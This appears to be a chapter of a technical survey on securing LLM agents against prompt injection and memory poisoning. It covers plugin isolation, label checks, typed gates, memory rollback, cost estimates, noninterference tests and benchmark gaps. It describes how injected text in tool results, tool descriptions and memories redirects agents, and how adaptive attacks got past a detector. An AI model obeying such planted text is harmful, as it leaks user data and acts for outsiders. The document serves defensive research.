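Requests from different users also share cache memory, where the bugs resemble those in ordinary programs. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 past memory-safety bugs from vLLM and SGLang, another serving system, and found 8 new ones. Some let one request read or overwrite another's data. Standard memory checkers miss them because all the requests' blocks lie inside one large allocation. KVGuard records which request may read or write each block. It slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, and is meant for testing rather than everyday use.

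### A memory for each plugin

IsolateGPT gives each plugin its own memory and asks the user before sharing anything from central memory, so Hexride's remark about Larkcab would stay in Hexride's memory. But the planner also uses earlier conversations, so anything from Hexride that appeared in an answer to the user could still influence a later plan. Separate memories also don't stop a stranger's email from poisoning the mail plugin's own memory.

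In IsolateGPT's test with the travel and health plugins, separation protects the user's privacy by keeping their heart surgery from the travel plugin, but it also withholds information that could matter for the trip. The user might need a wheelchair at the airport or want a warning about flying so soon after surgery, and the travel plugin can't offer either without that information.

The user also has to recognise that the health record is relevant, which would have happened automatically with a common memory. A better compromise is for the hub to search both memories and ask the user to approve passing one typed value, such as "needs a wheelchair: yes", to the travel plugin. The hub's model then reads private data from both plugins, so it must have no way of sending that data out itself.

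When several people share one device, the memory store also has to identify the user. *Bio-MemArt* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the user's face or palm with a template attached to each memory before searching. On face benchmarks, the system accepted 95.71% of owners and 0.86% of other people.

### Labels that last between requests

*SPA* lets an agent reuse earlier results without showing them to its planner. After a successful request, it stores three things about each result from a tool or a quarantined model:

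- The value itself, which the planner never reads.
- Its confidentiality and integrity labels.
- A description for later planners, which gives the value's format, why the earlier plan needed it, what it means and which request produced it.

It doesn't save the plans. For each new request, the planner receives the user's earlier requests and these descriptions, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. If the plan needs an old result, the planner adds a "retrieve" step, which returns the value with its original labels.

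A checker then follows the labels through the plan. Let C(*v*) and I(*v*) be the confidentiality and integrity of the data going into a tool *f*. The plan passes only if

C(*v*) ⊑ C_in(*f*) and I_in(*f*) ⊑ I(*v*),

where C_in(*f*) is the most secret data the tool may receive and I_in(*f*) is the lowest integrity it accepts. If any step fails, the system rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner try again, since repeated attempts could eventually find a way past the checker. *SPA* proves no general theorem about this design. Its assurance comes from checking each plan, and it depends on the developer setting the labels and tool policies correctly.

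Suppose the user asks the agent on Tuesday to send Sam Monday's Larkcab fare. The planner identifies a stored number as the fare and adds it to the email without reading it. But the number has low integrity because it came from Larkcab, so the checker rejects the plan if the mail tool accepts only trusted input. Unlike FIDES, *SPA* applies one integrity requirement to all of a tool's inputs, even the text of a message, which makes it stricter than this task needs.

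To test reuse, the researchers divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and ran 949 attacks on each configuration, using GPT-5.4 nano.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded | Available results reused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner reads stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
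| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

Hiding the stored values reduced task success by only 3.4 percentage points, so a planner can usually work from descriptions. The label checks reduced it far more, because they stopped about 45% of runs. There were also few attacks left for them to prevent, since the 0.2% was two attacks that the benchmark counted as successes even though *SPA* had rejected the plans.

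These attacks were a weak test of memory because they were not designed to stay inactive until a later request. MemoryDojo's attacks would be a harder test. They work because the harness places retrieved text in the model's context, but *SPA*'s planner never receives that text. A malicious tool description could still influence the plan and the descriptions saved with it. *SPA* has a mode that hides tool descriptions, as ACE does, but in that mode about three-quarters of runs failed to match the plan to real tools, and task success fell to 12.6% or less.

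### Write permission, expiry and rollback

An agent's memory can have separate permissions for reading and writing, as memory protection keys do. Serving systems also let requests that share cached text read the shared blocks but write only to their own. Similarly, a session that has read a stranger's email could still use saved notes but need the user's approval to add new ones. Instruction files need the same restriction, because the agent may later treat text it copied into them as more authoritative than the original source.

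Having a separate manager write memories is not enough. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, this reduced the rate at which false memories aimed at actions were written from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5, but the manager still read the conversation that the attacker had influenced. A manager that received only the user's own messages would be much harder to poison, but it would miss useful facts from documents, such as the date of the hotel booking.

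An expiry date limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm. In four of the systems MemoryDojo tested, the effect faded over later sessions even without an expiry date, as other memories competed for retrieval. In Letta, which loads core memories into every session, the attack still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Expiry therefore matters most for memories that the harness always loads.

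Neither expiry nor deletion works reliably if the entry has been copied. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may save a record of its actions that repeats the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the later retrievals of adapted poison included such a copy, and 13% contained only copies, so deleting the original would not have stopped them. A copy should inherit its source's expiry date as well as its label.

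For the same reason, Yang and colleagues' results favour rolling the whole memory back to a point before the poisoned session, although this also loses any good notes saved since. ChronoMem, a system that Zhang and Yang cite, provides version control and rollback for agent memory. The harness would have to restore summaries, instruction files and any retained cache to the same point, or the deleted text could return from one of them. Rollback doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

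## Testing and costing a compartmentalised agent: a worked example

A developer can combine labels, separate contexts, typed gates, sandboxes and divided memory in many ways to protect the ride assistant. The five configurations below all handle the same request to find the cheaper ride to the hotel and mail the price to Sam.

| Configuration | What it adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
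| A: one shared context | Nothing | Any plugin's text can change any later call |
| B: A with labels | The harness labels every item and checks the labels before each call | Text in tool descriptions, which the labels treat as trusted |
| C: a context per plugin, with free-text replies | A parent model receives only a short report from each plugin's context | An instruction inside a report |
| D: C with typed replies and a fixed plan | The planner writes a program before any plugin replies, and only numbers and addresses cross the gates | A false price or a wrong address |
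| E: D with sandboxed tool code and divided memory | Each plugin's code and notes stay in its own compartment | A false price or a wrong address |

### Which configurations are safer

Partial safety ordering ranks one configuration above another only if it keeps all of the other's protections and adds more. Here it gives A < C < D < E and A < B, which ranks seven of the ten pairs.

Neither B nor C is safer overall, because each stops an attack that the other can let through. Suppose Hexride's description contains an instruction to send all email to another address. In C, that text never reaches the parent or the mail tool's context. In B, it is in the shared context and labelled trusted, so the harness may allow the email. Now suppose Hexride's reply contains an instruction to include the whole booking document in the next fare request. C's parent might comply, but B's harness would block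 the request because Hexride is not a permitted reader of the booking.

B can't be ranked against D or E either, because D and E don't record where a value came from. If the assistant had to look up Sam's address, an attacker could replace it, as with Bob's. Adding labels to E would produce a sixth configuration that ranks above the other five.

D ranks above C only if the developer wrote or reviewed the tool descriptions that the planner reads. If the planner read the plugins' own descriptions instead, D would reopen a route that C had closed.

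### Tokens and model calls

This illustrative estimate assumes a system prompt of 3,000 tokens, five plugins (mail, drive, memory and the two fare services) with descriptions of 2,000 tokens each, and four tool calls that return 1,500 tokens each. It leaves out the user's request and most of what the models write.

In A, the model runs five times. Each run starts with 13,000 tokens of prompt and descriptions, and the results accumulate:

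5 × 13,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 80,000 input tokens.

In C, the parent also runs five times, but it needs only the system prompt, a 100-token summary of each plugin and, as they arrive, reports of 200 tokens each. Each of the four plugins in use has a model that runs twice, once to write the tool request and once to read the result:

parent: 5 × 3,500 + 200 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 19,500
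plugins: 4 × (5,000 + 6,500) = 46,000
total: 65,500 input tokens in 13 model calls.

In D, the planner runs once with all the descriptions. A quarantined model then reads the booking and each quote, with 200 tokens of instructions each time, and ordinary code handles the mail tool's confirmation:

13,000 + 3 × 1,700 = 18,100 input tokens in four model calls.

Prompt caching changes the comparison. Assume the service charges a tenth of the normal price for tokens it has already processed in the same context, and nothing extra to store them.

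| | A | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model calls | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Input tokens | 80,000 | 65,500 | 18,100 |
| Tokens read from the cache | 61,000 | 35,200 | 0 |
| Equivalent full-price tokens with caching | 25,100 | 33,820 | 18,100 |

Without caching, C uses 18% fewer input tokens than A because it doesn't resend every description on every run. With caching, C costs 35% more than A. But if all of C's contexts start with the same system prompt and can share one cached copy of it, C's total drops to 23,020, slightly below A's. Input tokens are therefore a weak basis for choosing between A and C. The eight extra model calls matter more because most of them make the user wait longer.

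D's low figure assumes that the planner's first program works. Without caching, D costs more than A once the planner needs six attempts; with caching, the threshold is seven. Retries help explain why CaMeL used several times as many tokens as an undefended agent in the tests described earlier, even though this estimate suggests it should use fewer.

B uses about as many tokens as A, and E about as many as D, because ordinary software does the added work. B's main drawback is that it refuses some tasks.

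Lefeuvre and colleagues could skip many measurements in FlexOS by assuming that safer configurations are slower. That doesn't work here because D is safer than C and may also have less overhead, so the developer has to measure all five configurations.

### The cost of a crossing

Each use of a plugin in C adds two model calls. In IsolateGPT, which has a similar design, tasks with one plugin took about seven seconds longer than in a shared context. On the rough assumption that a FlexOS gate takes 100 processor cycles, it takes about 45 nanoseconds on the 2.2 GHz processor that Lefeuvre and colleagues used, which makes the agent's crossing more than a hundred million times slower.

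A FlexOS user can reasonably put a gate around a scheduler that the application calls constantly. An agent can reasonably make only a few crossings that involve a model, so a developer should reserve separate contexts for places where trust changes, such as between Larkcab and Hexride. Two tools from the same company that constantly exchange data can usually share a context.

Checks in ordinary code can be much finer-grained. Jing's policy gate used no tokens and took 0.83 milliseconds to find a newly issued approval in a log of 50,000 entries. A harness can therefore run such a check on every argument of every call.

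FlexOS also reduced the overhead of crossings by moving more data in each one. The assistant could similarly ask Larkcab for fares at several times of day in one request. The list of times should stay short, though, because a long one could encode text.

### A noninterference test

To test whether Larkcab can influence Hexride's part of the task, the developer changes only Larkcab's reply and compares the requests that Hexride receives. It helps to test both a change in wording alone and a change in price. A change in wording alone should affect nothing later, including the email to Sam. A change in price may affect the email but should not affect the request to Hexride. The formal definition in *AgentSecBench* (2026) similarly allows for permitted flows and for the model's randomness.

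In D, this test can be exact. The developer saves the planner's program and the hotel's address, runs the program with both versions of Larkcab's reply, and checks that the requests to Hexride match byte for byte.

A and C need statistics because their models can behave differently on identical input, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Jing gave three models the same cases five times each at temperature 0, which removes deliberate random sampling. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, repeated identical attack tests through commercial services, and the outcome changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

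Suppose that 10% of requests to Hexride normally include a detail it doesn't need, such as the traveller's name, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each version of Larkcab's reply needs

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²
= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 197 runs,

or 394 in total. Detecting a rise to 15% takes about 680 runs per version, and a rise to 11% takes nearly 15,000.

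Five plugins form 20 ordered pairs, but the developer can change one plugin and observe the other four in the same runs. The test therefore needs only six versions, the original and five that each change one plugin. Dividing the 5% false-alarm risk among the 20 comparisons raises *n* to 374, so the whole test takes 2,244 runs. In A, that comes to about 56 million full-price tokens, even with caching. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of plugins, so for a large collection the developer can test only a sample of the pairs.

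The order of the tools can also distort the test. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, where a random setting in the Python interpreter determines the order in which the model receives the tools. Changing only that setting altered up to 17% of an agent's results. Sorting the tools by name raised the attack success rate by up to 19 percentage points compared with the reverse order, because the benchmark's naming style put the attacker's tool first. The developer should therefore shuffle the tools and use the same set of orders for both versions. The changed text should also have the same length as the original.

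Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, ran a small test of this kind on an agent that scores job descriptions by how well they suit a candidate. They ran the original prompt and three altered versions three times each on 12 job descriptions. Adding an irrelevant job category to a shared rules file raised the score for how well a candidate's CV matched the job by 0.17 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). Adding an unrelated module about recipes or changing the format had no detectable effect. None of the agent's recommendations changed, so a test of those alone would have missed the shift. But the CV score depends fairly directly on the edited table of job categories, so this is weaker evidence of interference between unrelated modules than Lin and Liu suggest.

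A test that finds no differences doesn't prove noninterference. If none of 300 runs shows an unwanted change, the true rate of such changes could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A stronger argument for D is that Larkcab's reply never enters the computation that writes Hexride's request. The test then checks whether the developer built that separation correctly.

### Fuzzing the typed gates

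ConfFuzz treated one side of a software interface as hostile and altered what it sent. The same approach works for testing a gate that should accept only a price. The developer replaces Hexride's reply with negative numbers, very large numbers, prices in the wrong currency, digits from other alphabets, extra fields, two answers at once, or no answer. In each case, the gate should either pass on a number in the permitted range or record that the price is missing. The address field needs the most attention because it carries text.

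Error messages need the same treatment. Many parsers include the rejected input in the error message, so a harness that returns the error to the planner for another attempt can pass Hexride's raw text through the gate.

Some faults appear only after a value has passed its check. In an early version of Jing's system, an attacker could obtain approval for a file, swap the file and have the system run the replacement. Two of seven tests of this attack deleted a decoy file. Having the executor recheck the file just before running it raised the share of blocked changes from 61.3% to 90.3% but did not affect the main attack success rate. Another version allowed some approvals to be reused. Jing reports four defects, all found through testing rather than design review. One was easy to miss because it made the system stricter.

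### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks that get past a particular defence. Its attacker places one text where the agent will read it while handling several user requests, and counts how often the agent obeys. A language model then uses the results of earlier attempts to write a new text, and the process repeats for a few rounds. The attacker has no access to the agent's model or defence. On GPT-4o mini, a detector called PIGuard stopped all of the original benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

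For the ride assistant, the attacker should control Hexride's description, replies and error messages. The attacker should also know which types the gates accept, since a real plugin developer could probably work that out. In D and E, the search should cover misleading values as well as persuasive text. A successful attack might redirect the email, obtain the booking, change Larkcab's reported price or leave a note that affects a later session.

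Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request took its actions from the content, as in "do what this email asks". The ride request names its actions and takes only the address and prices from the content. A test set should contain both kinds of request, because people use both.

### Tasks that need several plugins

An agent that does nothing is secure by most measures, so the developer also has to run ordinary tasks on every configuration. Bounite and Iklassov show that a security score alone can mislead. On one agent, a defence that puts a warning around the user's task lowered the attack success rate by about 25 percentage points, but in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool call. In other runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting error, and the benchmark reported a 0% attack success rate. The developer should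 count failed runs separately and report how often the agent acted.

The tasks should include some that a fixed plan can't handle, such as using a fare service that requires a one-time code from an email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 such tasks, which take 7.1 steps and involve 3.17 applications on average. Each requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without a defence and 30.0% with DRIFT, which can adjust its plan. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any.

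That result overstates the problem for a user whose requests are mostly predictable. If 30% of a user's tasks need a new plan midway and D fails all of those, D can still complete up to 70%. The developer could send the tasks that need replanning to a more flexible configuration with fewer permissions. The user's request alone should determine which configuration handles a task. If a failed tool call could trigger the switch, Hexride could reach the weaker configuration by failing.

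### What the standard benchmarks cover

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools. In each case, the agent receives a prepared tool result containing an injected instruction, and the benchmark records whether the agent makes the attacker's call. This measures a model's reaction at one step, but most of a compartmentalised agent's defences operate over several steps.

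AgentDojo runs the whole task. It places injections where outsiders could plausibly write, such as in an email's text, then uses fixed rules to check the resulting state, such as whether money moved (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)). It suits B and D well because it measures both completed tasks and successful attacks. But a check of the final state can miss private data that the agent puts into a fare request if this leaves no other trace. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking the whole sequence of actions instead.

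| Average per task | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools available | 2 | 19.87 | 33.33 |
| Steps | 1 | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Applications | 1 | 1.38 | 3.17 |

AgentDojo tasks use an average of 1.38 applications each, so one plugin has little opportunity to interfere with another. Li and colleagues counted only 6 tasks out of 97 that require the agent to change its plan, so the benchmark favours fixed plans.

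The standard tests also assume that the tools are honest. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, added a malicious tool to AgentDojo and put the same text either in its results or in its description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among 13 models, the model that seemed safer in one test seemed less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. For most models, testing only the results underestimated the risk slightly (the median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points), but nobody could know in advance which models were the exceptions.

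Some defences can also work against attacks through tool results but not against attacks through tool descriptions. In a smaller test by Sakib and colleagues, repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks through results from 18.1% to 10.4%, while the rate for attacks through descriptions rose slightly from 51.1% to 54.6%. A tool filter stopped both kinds of attack, but ordinary task success fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

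Newer benchmarks such as MCPTox and MCP-SafetyBench include malicious MCP servers or tool descriptions. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) compared several of these in *MCP-DPT* and found that none specifies which component should stop each attack. The developer of a compartmentalised agent needs that information to learn which boundary failed. A simple remedy is to write down, before each test, which gate should stop the attack and which should catch it if the first fails.

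The other gap is in testing long sessions. AgentDojo ends after one task, so its scores don't reflect any benefit from E's divided memory. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) used three sessions. The first tested whether a planted instruction worked, the second gave the agent unrelated work during which it could rewrite its memory, and the third tested the instruction again. They also checked whether the instruction was still in the files at the end. They planted it directly in the files, so a test of E should start earlier, with a malicious reply from Hexride, to find out whether text from that reply can reach another plugin's memory.

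### Signs of a failed design

Some failures are easier to spot in daily use than in a benchmark.

- **Users approve requests by habit.** A high approval rate could simply mean that most requests are reasonable. The developer can find out by occasionally adding a simulated request that nobody should approve, such as sending the booking to an unrelated plugin. If users approve it, their consent isn't protecting anything.
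- **Labels almost always read "untrusted".** Label creep has then gone so far that the harness will either refuse most work or depend on a growing list of exceptions. The developer should count both.
- **Raw text comes back through a gate.** The developer can put a different random string in each plugin's replies and search every other context, memory and error log for it. Hexride's string in D's planner is a fault. Its absence is weaker evidence, since a model may have paraphrased the text around it.
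- **A gate never rejects anything.** It may have nothing to reject, or a software update may have disconnected it. The tests can fail in the same quiet way: one of Jing's simulated faults stopped taking effect after a code change, and the system's score fell for reasons unrelated to its security. Sending each gate one value that it must refuse, after every update, would catch a disconnected gate before an attacker does.
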